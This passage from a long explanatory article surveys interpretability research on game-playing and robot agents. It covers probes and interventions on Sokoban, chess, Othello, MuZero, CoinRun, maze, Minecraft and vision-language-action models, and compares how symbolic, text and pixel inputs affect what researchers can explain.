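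An agent's input can also be symbolic without its internal grid matching the squares of the board. In another of the researchers' tasks, the agent must navigate a symbolic 32 × 32 grid with one number per square. One encoder layer has a stride of 2, so the internal grid has only 16 × 16 positions, each covering four squares. DRC(3,3) still solved 99 percent of these levels. In Atari, the strides multiply to 16 and produce a 14 × 10 grid that matches regions of the screen rather than squares of a board. The DRC matched or beat the best published scores in three of the five games the researchers tried. None of the four papers looked for plans inside the navigation or Atari agents.

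The grid seems to matter for the agent as well as for the people studying it. Guez and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same Sokoban sprites but flattened the encoder's output into a single list. The best of these solved 74 percent of levels, against 99 percent for the DRC, and a smaller one did not improve when given extra waiting time. The flattened networks were weaker players in general, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that a network with no internal board may not plan at all. That would be a bigger problem for interpretability than a plan stored in a format that is hard to read.

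Most of the methods in the table above would work unmodified on a sprite-trained DRC, because they start from the internal grid. Even the raw-board comparison would change little. A linear probe would receive 192 numbers per square instead of seven, but those numbers would contain the same information because each square can show only seven different pictures.

The account of how routes begin would need the most work if the agent saw pixels. Taufeeque and colleagues' encoder is purely linear, so they could multiply its two layers and the next set of weights into a single 9 × 9 filter. With three colours, this filter has 243 weights for each channel, and they could draw it and see that it starts a route beside a box or a target. Guez and colleagues by default used ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, between layers, which prevents this simplification. Even without ReLU, the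 combined filter would be 36 pixels wide and have 36 × 36 × 3 = 3,888 weights for each channel, most of them responding to fragments of sprites. The agent might still plan in the same way, but one picture of the filter would no longer be enough to show how a route starts.

### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues repeated some of their tests on two other DRCs, one with one layer and nine ticks and the other with nine layers and one tick. They found plans in both networks with probes and could redirect both with interventions, although the interventions had to be four times as strong in the nine-layer network. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated some of their tests on the smallest version, DRC(1,1). Their box probe scored 72.3, and the plan improved when the network had time to wait but covered fewer future moves.

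The more demanding comparison is with a ResNet, a deep convolutional network that keeps no memory between moves. The two groups have different evidence on whether a ResNet also plans, though on a quick reading they seem to agree that it does.

| | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Bush and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 9 blocks, mostly 64 channels | 24 blocks, 32 channels |
| Box plan improves until | About block 4 | About block 10 |
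| Best evidence from probes | F1 of 84.5 from all blocks together, 63.9 from the best single block | Probes on single blocks, compared with the raw board |
| Interventions | None reported | Very successful at the first block, less so later |

The introduction to the 2024 paper describes the ResNet's plan representation as causal. By the paper's own definition, a plan is causally represented only if changing the activations also changes the plan, but neither the appendix on the ResNet nor the one on DRC(1,1) reports any interventions on activations. For these two networks, the researchers showed only that the plan can be read from the activations. Bush and colleagues did intervene on a ResNet, but it was deeper and received the one-hot board.

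Bush and colleagues' interventions worked best at the first block, even though the probes are less accurate there than later on. They suggest that the network forms a plan early and refines it afterwards, so an early change has more influence. This is plausible, but they call the ResNet evidence preliminary. The two appendices agree fairly well where they overlap, since in both networks the box plan stops improving a little before the halfway point.

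The ResNet that Bush and colleagues trained has no memory, but it does have a grid, which it never shrinks. These experiments therefore show that the finding doesn't depend on the DRC's recurrence, but they didn't change the alignment or the input format.

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, a game in which the agent collects food in a 13 × 13 maze while ghosts chase it. They first probed for the label that had worked in Sokoban, the direction from which the agent will next enter each square, and found little sign of it. After some experimenting, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps. This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban result because they chose the label after seeing what worked and ran no interventions. The input was again symbolic, with 14 numbers per square.

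### What remains untested with sprites

The only comparison across input formats comes from separate studies of the agents' behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2019 results of Guez and colleagues on a colour-coded board. Their learning curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet were compatible with the originals, but the curve for DRC(1,1) was not. The benefit of waiting was similar, at 4.7 percent compared with about 5 percent in the 2019 study. Reducing the input from 19,200 numbers to 300 made little visible difference to how well the main network learned or how much it gained from extra time.

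Similar behaviour makes a similar mechanism more likely but doesn't establish one. None of the four papers probes a DRC trained on sprites or intervenes on its plan, so none replicates the internal findings on the original images. To check whether the mechanism is the same, researchers could train matched agents on both inputs and run the same probes and interventions on each.

The sprite agent probably has a readable plan, given its encoder's 10 × 10 grid. It has the same kind of memory, with one position per square, and it faces the same puzzle. This expectation applies only to images that divide neatly into squares. If the camera scrolled or showed the board at an angle, the network would first have to build its own map, and these studies don't show whether it would lay that map out on its grid.

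## Does it matter whether a game-playing network is shown the board or must infer it?

A Sokoban agent receives the whole board at every step, so it never has to work out where the boxes are from earlier moves. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero also receive the current position, as a stack of grids, one for each type of piece. Othello-GPT and several chess models, however, receive only a list of moves and must follow the game from the start to work out what is on each square.

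### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both to look further ahead. In chess, the network receives 14 grids for each of the last eight positions, 12 showing where each player's pieces stand and two recording repetitions. Seven more grids hold facts such as whose turn it is and who can still castle. The input has 14 × 8 + 7 = 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares, or 7,616 numbers.

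In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in the network's activations. They defined a concept as any function of the position, such as "the player has both bishops". Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with handwritten scores for features such as king safety, and the researchers wrote 116 more. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at each of the network's 20 blocks and at many points in the network's training. A penalty kept most of the probes' weights at zero.

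A probe ten blocks into a well-trained network could predict more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score, but early in training it could predict very little. Probes for whether checkmate was threatened became more accurate from block to block, which suggests that the network computes some consequences of possible moves.

The input already determines the value of every concept, so the network can't add information about any of them. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image with scrambled pixels, which contains the same information as the original but is harder to understand. Layers can make information easier for a simple probe to read, and the researchers measured this by training probes on the raw input as well as on the layers. Some concepts needed no computation, such as the number of pieces each player had, which was easy to read from the input and from every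 layer, even before training.

The grid layout can also make a probe underestimate what the network represents. Suppose one channel marks the square of any queen that the player can capture. A probe with few weights may cover only the squares where queens are most often captured and miss captures elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues did not use causal interventions to test whether the network uses these concepts.

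Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the AlphaZero probing on open-source Leela models with almost the same architecture. They used eight concepts, a control with random labels, and 12 stages of training. The results were very similar. The models first learned to represent whether the player was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was under threat. Since the input was also nearly the same, this supports the original finding but doesn't test whether it depends on the input format.

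Hammersborg and Strümke also trained a mask that hides as many pieces as possible while a network still predicts good moves. This is easier with a symbolic board, where hiding a piece means changing a one to a zero. Their early attempts with images were much less stable. Even in chess, the mask was hard to interpret. In one checkmate puzzle, it assigned low importance to the king under attack, probably because the network could infer the king's usual square from the pieces around it. When the researchers moved the king to a less likely square, its importance rose.

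### Looking ahead in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a later version of Leela that is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens and moves information between them through components called attention heads. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, so the network is spatially aligned by design.

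The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. Each has one winning line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply as the second. To test whether Leela's choice of first move depends on the third move, they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first.

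Copying the activations for the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Each head has a table of weights that set how much information passes between each pair of squares. Setting one of the network's roughly 1.5 million such weights to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe modelled on this head predicted the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a randomly initialised copy of Leela.

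As in Sokoban, the input contains no future moves, but the tests rely on spatial alignment. Besides the position, Leela's input gives each square a code for the other squares that some type of piece could reach from it in one move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads that roughly follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and this code may have made such heads easier to learn. They think the exact encoding probably matters little, because the network can learn to transform it, but they did not train a version without the code.

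Later studies of the same network found that look-ahead varies with the position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, but the effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle, for example on whether successive moves landed on the same square. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers alternative lines of play.

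In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move is the network's top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and when the researchers steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. So even when the board is fully visible and a mechanism has been correctly identified, knowing that mechanism may not be enough to predict the move.

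### Othello from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between it and another disc of the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict a legal next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are filled at the start.

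Othello-GPT's input doesn't specify the colours of the discs, which discs have flipped or which squares are next to each other, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues retrained the network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, its predictions were illegal only 0.02 percent of the time on a test set that included such games.

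After each move, a layer of Othello-GPT produces a single list of 512 numbers rather than a grid that could be compared with the board, so any information about the 64 squares has to be in that list. The researchers therefore trained a separate probe for each square on the whole list to classify the square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, had an error rate of 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with at least 25.4 percent on an untrained network. Linear probes on the trained network had an error rate of at least 20.4 percent.

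The researchers then changed the activations until a probe decoded a different colour for one disc. If the network uses this internal board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the changed board. It nearly always did, averaging 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

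A network can therefore have a readable internal board without receiving one and without spatial alignment. Its input is still quite convenient because each token corresponds to exactly one square. An initially empty square becomes occupied when its token appears and stays occupied, so only the colours are difficult to work out.

### "Black" and "white", or "mine" and "yours"?

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.0 percent for linear probes that classified discs as black or white.

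A little algebra explains the difference. Let *owner* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", let *turn* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let *colour* be +1 for black and −1 for white. Then

*colour* = *owner* × *turn*

If the network stores *owner* and *turn* separately, a linear probe can only combine them as a weighted sum plus a constant. A disc is black when both values are +1 or both are −1, so the probe's output must be positive in both cases. Adding the two outputs cancels the weighted terms, so the constant must be positive. By the same argument, the two white cases require a negative constant. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, even though the network has all the information.

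*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that the black-and-white linear probe did worse than a simple baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. That probe scored 74.5 percent. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 98.6 percent, closing 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. Both studies used the same network and input, so the difference in results came entirely from the researchers' choice of variables. Nanda and colleagues describe the original labels as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

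The better labels also made the network easier to control. Adding one fixed vector per layer to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner, and the predicted moves then had 0.10 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network represents which discs the latest move has flipped.

The designers of AlphaZero and Leela had already built this coding into the input. Both networks receive a board turned to face the player to move, with pieces labelled as that player's or the opponent's. Jenner and colleagues point out that Leela therefore doesn't have to learn the symmetry between White and Black. A handcrafted input can also help interpreters by suggesting which variables to look for, whereas researchers had to discover them in Othello-GPT.

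Researchers can also derive the variables from the network. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero without choosing them in advance, then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them from example positions.

### Chess games as text

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in records of real chess games. This input is less convenient than Othello-GPT's. The move "Nf3" takes three characters and gives the knight's destination but not its starting square, so the model must infer which knight moved. Karvonen could still read the board from the model's activations with linear probes, and could change the model's internal board by editing those activations.

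The model had also learned to estimate how skilled the players were, which helps it predict their moves. Adding a vector for greater skill raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. Othello-GPT was trained on random games, where estimating skill would not help predict moves.

A network can also receive the board itself as text. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a chess transformer whose input describes the current position in 79 tokens. The transformer plays standard chess at grandmaster level but struggles with Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. So access to the full board doesn't guarantee that what a network has learned will work in unfamiliar positions.

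*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) comes closest to directly comparing the two formats. It found that access to the board state during training improved a model's performance when training data was limited. That result concerns the model's performance, not its internal workings. Li and colleagues proposed comparing Othello-GPT with an Othello program that receives the actual board, but none of the studies described here makes that comparison.

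### One board or many local rules?

Researchers have found internal representations of the Othello board in other networks that received lists of moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven types of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello moves and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work found a linear board representation even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

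How Othello-GPT uses the board is less clear. Nanda and colleagues found that from around move 30, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, which conflicts with the simplest explanation, that the network works out the position first and then the legal moves. With few empty squares left, a simple rule such as "empty and surrounded by my discs" may be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so they suggest that the network uses several circuits.

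*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites 2024 work by jylin04 and colleagues that found Othello-GPT's world model to be fragmented. On this view, the network applies many local rules, each covering a particular pattern of squares, and has no general procedure for updating the board. A probe could still read an accurate board from the rules' combined results.

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether models treat whole sequences consistently. If two different lists of moves lead to the same position, the same moves should be legal after both. Across game playing, logic puzzles and navigation, they found world models that were "far less coherent than they appear".

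Probe accuracy can hide this kind of problem because it is an average over squares. A probe with 99.6 percent accuracy makes an average of 64 × 0.004 = 0.26 mistakes per 64-square board, or about one every four boards. A single wrong square can change which moves are legal. Some mistakes may come from the probe rather than the network, so neither high accuracy nor an occasional error shows whether the network's own representation of the board is coherent.

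The input format affects how much an explanation has to cover. Leela receives the position again every turn, so it can choose a bad move but can't lose track of where the pieces are. For a network that receives only moves, an explanation has to cover both how the network tracks the board and how it uses that information.

### Recovering boards and screens from MuZero

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to determine the result of each possible move. Its successor, MuZero, receives the current board or screen but has to learn to predict the results of moves. One network converts the observation into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and a second updates the hidden state for each imagined move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that the hidden state only has to help predict good moves and future rewards, so it doesn't have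 to contain a picture of the game.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, and added a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct the observation from the hidden state. The table shows what the decoder recovered from positions typical of late training.

| Game | Numbers in the input | Recovered from the current observation | Recovered after imagined moves |
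|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9 × 9) | 1,458 | Accurate stones | Clear for a few moves, blurry by 20 |
| Gomoku (15 × 15) | 900 | Mostly accurate, with some blurry extra stones | Clear for a few moves, blurry by 20 |
| Breakout | 294,912 | Most outlines, but no ball | Blurry paddle and blocks |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 294,912 | Most outlines, but blurry moving objects | Pac-Man and ghosts still blurry |
| Pong | 294,912 | Most objects, with a blurry ball | Ball still blurry |

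Boards were also easier to recover over longer sequences. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded positions followed the real game fairly closely even when MuZero predicted the whole game from the start. In the Atari games, the decoded images stayed close for about five steps, the number MuZero was trained to predict.

Guei and colleagues conclude that MuZero generally learns better hidden states when observations are visually simple. Their results fit this explanation, but the games also differ in their rules, their length and how objects move, and the researchers used different training settings for the two groups. Training MuZero on Go with the board drawn as a screen-sized picture would separate the effect of the image from that of the game.

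A poor reconstruction also doesn't mean that the information is missing. MuZero averaged 359 points in Breakout with the decoder attached, which would be very difficult without some information about the ball. The ball covers only a few pixels, so a decoder can leave it out and still reproduce most of the screen. In a board game, each stone has its own number in the input, so leaving one out increases the reconstruction error much more.

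The decoder's training also affected the hidden states. The reconstructions in Go were clear at every setting the researchers tried, but those in Breakout were mostly wrong until the researchers gave reconstruction about 25 times the weight they had chosen for Go. MuZero may therefore have kept some of the detail recovered from the Atari games because training rewarded it for doing so. A probe for the ball's position, trained afterwards on an unmodified MuZero, would be a better test of what the network needs to play.

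## What has been explained in agents that see raw pixels?

Decoding a screen from MuZero's hidden state shows what information the network keeps, but not how it uses that information to choose a move. To explain the choice, researchers first have to find out whether the network represents things like balls and enemies. They have looked for such representations in agents that play Atari games, a platform game, mazes and Minecraft, and more recently in models that control robot arms.

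### Saliency maps

To make a saliency map, a researcher changes a small part of the image, for example by blurring it, and measures the effect on the network's output:

saliency of a patch = change in the output when the patch is blurred

Doing this for every patch produces a heat map. Other versions calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or cover whole objects.

A saliency map shows which regions of an image affect an agent's output, but the reader has to infer why. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about Atari agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 equated the bright regions with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three had further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to refute, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood"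 it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind in a reimplementation of Atari games, where they could move an object or change the score and have the game draw the new screen. Blurring, by contrast, produces screens that the game could never show.

In Breakout, the saliency map is bright around a tunnel through the bricks, but how bright depends on where the tunnel is. The brightness faded when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore it. This is evidence against the popular explanation that agents learn to aim the ball at the tunnel, because the bright area should then follow the tunnel when it moves sideways.

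In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player. The researchers reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent played worse in every case, by differing amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The agent therefore depended on the score display, which a handcrafted observation would probably leave out, but the map could not show how. The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. The researchers found almost no relationship between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, even when they changed the enemies' positions.

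These tests show that explanations based on saliency maps need separate tests, but not that every such explanation is wrong, because they cover two games and one training algorithm. The tests also required direct control of brick positions, scores and enemies, so the researchers needed handcrafted variables to check claims about an agent that saw only pixels.

### Object detectors in a CoinRun agent

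CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. In 2020, researchers trained a network on it for about two billion steps and looked for representations of objects in its hidden layers. The network received one 64 × 64 colour image at a time, or 12,288 numbers, and had no memory. Two shaded squares in the corner of the image showed the player's horizontal and vertical speed, so a small part of the observation was handcrafted.

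Besides choosing actions, the network estimated its chance of finishing the level. The researchers divided this estimate among the activations in one layer, using a method called integrated gradients:

attribution of an activation = its value × the average slope of the estimate

The slope is how much the estimate changes per unit of that activation, averaged as the whole layer rises from zero to its actual values. The attributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate when the layer is zero. If those two estimates are 95 and 60 percent, the attributions add up to 35 percentage points. A coin detector should usually get a positive attribution and a buzzsaw detector a negative one.

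The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the layer's 32 channels to a few groups that a person could follow. The method finds channels that tend to contribute together. They then looked at the image patches that activated each group most. Some groups responded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. These labels were approximate, since the coin group also responded to the speed square when the player was running right at full speed.

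The detectors helped to explain particular mistakes. At one point, the network's estimated chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 percent because it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The agent failed about one level in 200, often because it had no memory. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw, and the agent jumped towards the hidden blade.

To test the labels, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer receive a chosen detector's signal. If *v* is the direction of the detector and *a* is the list of activations at one position, the edit has the effect of replacing *a* with

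*a*′ = *a* − (*v*·*a* / ‖*v*‖²) *v*

Removing the buzzsaw detector raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37 to 12.76 percent and hardly changed other kinds of failure. This is strong evidence that the network used the detector. But with the detector intact, making the buzzsaws invisible raised the share to 32.20 percent, so the network must have had other ways to detect visible buzzsaws.

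Correctly identifying a detector may still reveal little about what the agent is trying to do. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. Later tests with altered levels showed that the agent was heading for the end rather than the coin, though these levels also lacked the speed squares, so they differed from the training levels in more than one way. The 2020 researchers had already warned that attributions can be misleading when two things always appear together. If coins and long walls both mark the end of a level, a network can add one percentage point to its estimate for each, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, and get the same result.

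### Do varied levels make features readable?

The researchers could read only the middle layer well. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorised colour patterns, and later ones contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. The readable layer dealt with the layout of objects, which the game also randomised. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training examples vary enough at that level. With too little variety, a network can memorise its examples instead of learning general features.

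To test this, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features were interpretable, without being told how many levels it was trained on. The table shows the average results.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
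| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network received images in the same format, yet the share of interpretable features rose from under a fifth to more than four fifths. Pixel input therefore can't be the only reason a network is hard to interpret. In CartPole, a narrow range of inputs made a short rule sufficient, but here a narrow range seems to have let the network rely on memorised details.

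The ratings were subjective, and one network trained on 100 levels received ratings of 52.5 and 8.75 percent. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels, and they stopped once the trend looked clear. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven". They also varied the sprites' appearance, but this did not make a standard technique for visualising features work better.

Research on generalisation supports part of the reasoning. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that always met the same sequence of levels became good at the first several but learned almost nothing that helped on random sequences. Their training resembled the usual Atari set-up, so if the diversity hypothesis is right, Atari agents should have few readable features.

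A later CoinRun experiment bears on the hypothesis, though it didn't vary the number of levels. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict rewards rather than choose actions. The networks received two consecutive frames and had to output 10 if the player had just reached the coin and 0 otherwise. One network's average squared error on new examples was 0.046, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the mean. But when Filan edited 16 successful examples so that the player jumped up to a coin overhead, the network's average prediction was 0.15, though the correct output was 10. It also predicted an average of 7.3 for pairs of random-pixel images.

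Linear probes could not read the distance between player and coin precisely from this network. On frames where the coin was visible, the best probe's squared error was 0.86, compared with 1.83 for guessing the mean. The probes averaged each channel over the whole screen, so they could have missed the distance if the network stored it as two positions on a grid. Even so, the edited examples show that the network was not using the distance correctly.

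The expected feature did not appear even though the levels varied, but this may not count against the hypothesis. The player and coin may have been arranged in nearly the same way at each success, in which case the hypothesis would not predict a general distance feature. The hypothesis is hard to refute without an independent way to measure variety at each level of abstraction.

In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) used CoinRun and three related games because their levels are generated. In Atari's fixed scenes, a network may group two moments together only because their pixels are similar. In the generated levels, the groups corresponded to recognisable stretches of play, and 15 human raters mostly agreed that they were meaningful. The network had an added component that formed the groups and fed them back into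 the policy, so an ordinary agent might not organise its features as clearly.

### A maze drawn as an image

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Predictions based on three distances, such as how far the cheese is from the point where the two routes divide, were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese.

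About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels that were active near the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze. The agent's preferred action at the dividing point changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, along with some other information about the maze.

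Raising a single activation among the 32,768 in this layer often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. The researchers measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to a target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Placing cheese at the target worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

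The agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image, but the maze is a 25 × 25 grid seen from above, and the camera never moves. Each maze square is about two and a half pixels wide. Each position in the 16 × 16 internal grid is four pixels wide, or about one and a half squares, so the researchers had to rescale one grid to fit the other. As in Sokoban, an inexact match was still useful. The result is weaker evidence about images in which the camera moves or objects change size.

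Mini and colleagues also steered the agent by changing its activations. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, took the difference in activations, and subtracted it while the agent was choosing a move. The agent then often ignored the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect, which would be surprising if it simply represented how much the agent wants cheese. The work located a goal and showed how to change it, but did not explain how the network finds a route through the maze.

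### A Minecraft agent with six seconds of memory

VPT (Video PreTraining) plays Minecraft from a first-person view. It has 250 million parameters and learned first from 70,000 hours of human play and then by reinforcement learning. Its main task, crafting a diamond pickaxe, takes it three to ten minutes when it succeeds, but its attention heads can attend only to the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

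*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined which frames these heads weighted most. They were usually the last three or four, plus a few older ones, such as the moment when a block broke. The researchers suggest that the older frames help the agent recognise which part of the task it has reached, but call this speculative. When they wiped the memory at every step, the agent barely managed to chop one log and could not craft anything. The agent therefore needs its memory, though this doesn't show what each remembered frame contributes.

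The researchers also tried to find the components behind a particular action by setting attention outputs to zero one at a time. The agent picks its actions partly at random, so a fair comparison of its behaviour would take many runs for each of the 8,192 outputs. At 15 minutes of processor time per run, 100 runs per output would take about 23 years on one processor. They instead replayed one recorded episode of 300 frames and measured changes in the probability of attacking. Removing a single output made a noticeable difference only when the agent was already uncertain whether to attack.

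For the best-known result, Jucys and colleagues changed the game by placing a villager dressed in brown under some leaves and holding it still with invisible barriers. In about 30 percent of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. The researchers thought of this test because image-recognition networks often rely on misleading cues, so the discovery did not depend on understanding VPT's attention heads. In a preliminary test, allowing attacks only when the agent was at least 99 percent certain prevented this, but the agent then got stuck while trying to dig.

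All these results come from one trained copy of VPT. The researchers warn that copies trained from different random starting points might behave differently towards the villager. They briefly tried a related agent and got it to chop village houses, which suggests that such mistakes aren't unique to one network.

### Robot models borrow names from language

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further to output robot movements. Because of the earlier training, researchers have a vocabulary for naming parts of the network, even though the cameras supply pixels.

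Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used that vocabulary on two such models, OpenVLA and π0. In each of the layers they studied, the output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σ activation*ᵢ* × vector*ᵢ*

Each vector makes some tokens more likely, so a researcher can label it by listing its top tokens. In π0's parent model, one vector favoured "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". After robot training, a similar proportion of vectors had a recognisable pattern as before, although the model now had to produce only movements.

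Häon and colleagues steered a robot by choosing vectors associated with a word such as "slow" and setting their activations to a fixed value. In simulation, "fast" vectors produced movements that were 27.73 percent larger on average than "slow" ones. After further training on demonstrations that varied in speed or height, they tested the method on a real robot arm. "Low" vectors made the arm lift a toy less high. In the speed test, the arm always carried out the unsteered movement, and the researchers compared it with the movements the steered models predicted. "Slow" vectors reduced the size of the predicted movements. "High" and "fast" vectors gave results much like those with no intervention.

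These experiments link a word to a change in movement, but they don't explain how the model locates the toy or plans a grasp. Häon and colleagues also found that a vector's meaning could shift between models and tasks, so a list of labels from one robot may not work on another.

Recent studies use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of learned features, only a few of them active at a time. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that each activation mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as the gripper's action, is spread over several activations. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features, at most 64 active at once, to 500 robot attempts to look for patterns linked to success or failure.

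Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested whether robots could still do their tasks when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations. The newer model, π0.5, was hardly affected and succeeded at least 95 percent of the time at every layer tested. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.0 percent to zero with the reconstruction at layer 16, even though it captured 99.9 percent of the variation in the activations. OpenVLA chooses each movement as seven tokens with 256 possible values each, so small errors can change the chosen value and build up over many steps. A reconstruction can be very accurate on average and still lose something the task needs, such as the ball in a decoded Breakout screen.

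Jin and colleagues labelled events using the path of the robot's hand, the state of its gripper and the camera images, then looked for features that changed at those events. They could not label features by the words that activate them, as researchers do with language models. In OpenVLA, suppressing some of the features found this way lowered the success rate. In π0.5, changing single features in the part that processes images and language had little effect, while almost any selected change in the part that generates movements made the robot fail. Those failures don't show what each changed feature was for. The method also misses events that leave the hand's path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

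Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results on game-playing agents too. In deep Q-networks, which first became known for playing Atari from pixels, many features looked readable, but an unusually large number never became active. In the Sokoban network, which took a colour-coded board as input, Taufeeque and colleagues found that individual channels already contained every readable feature their autoencoders identified.

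### Why are there so few complete algorithms?

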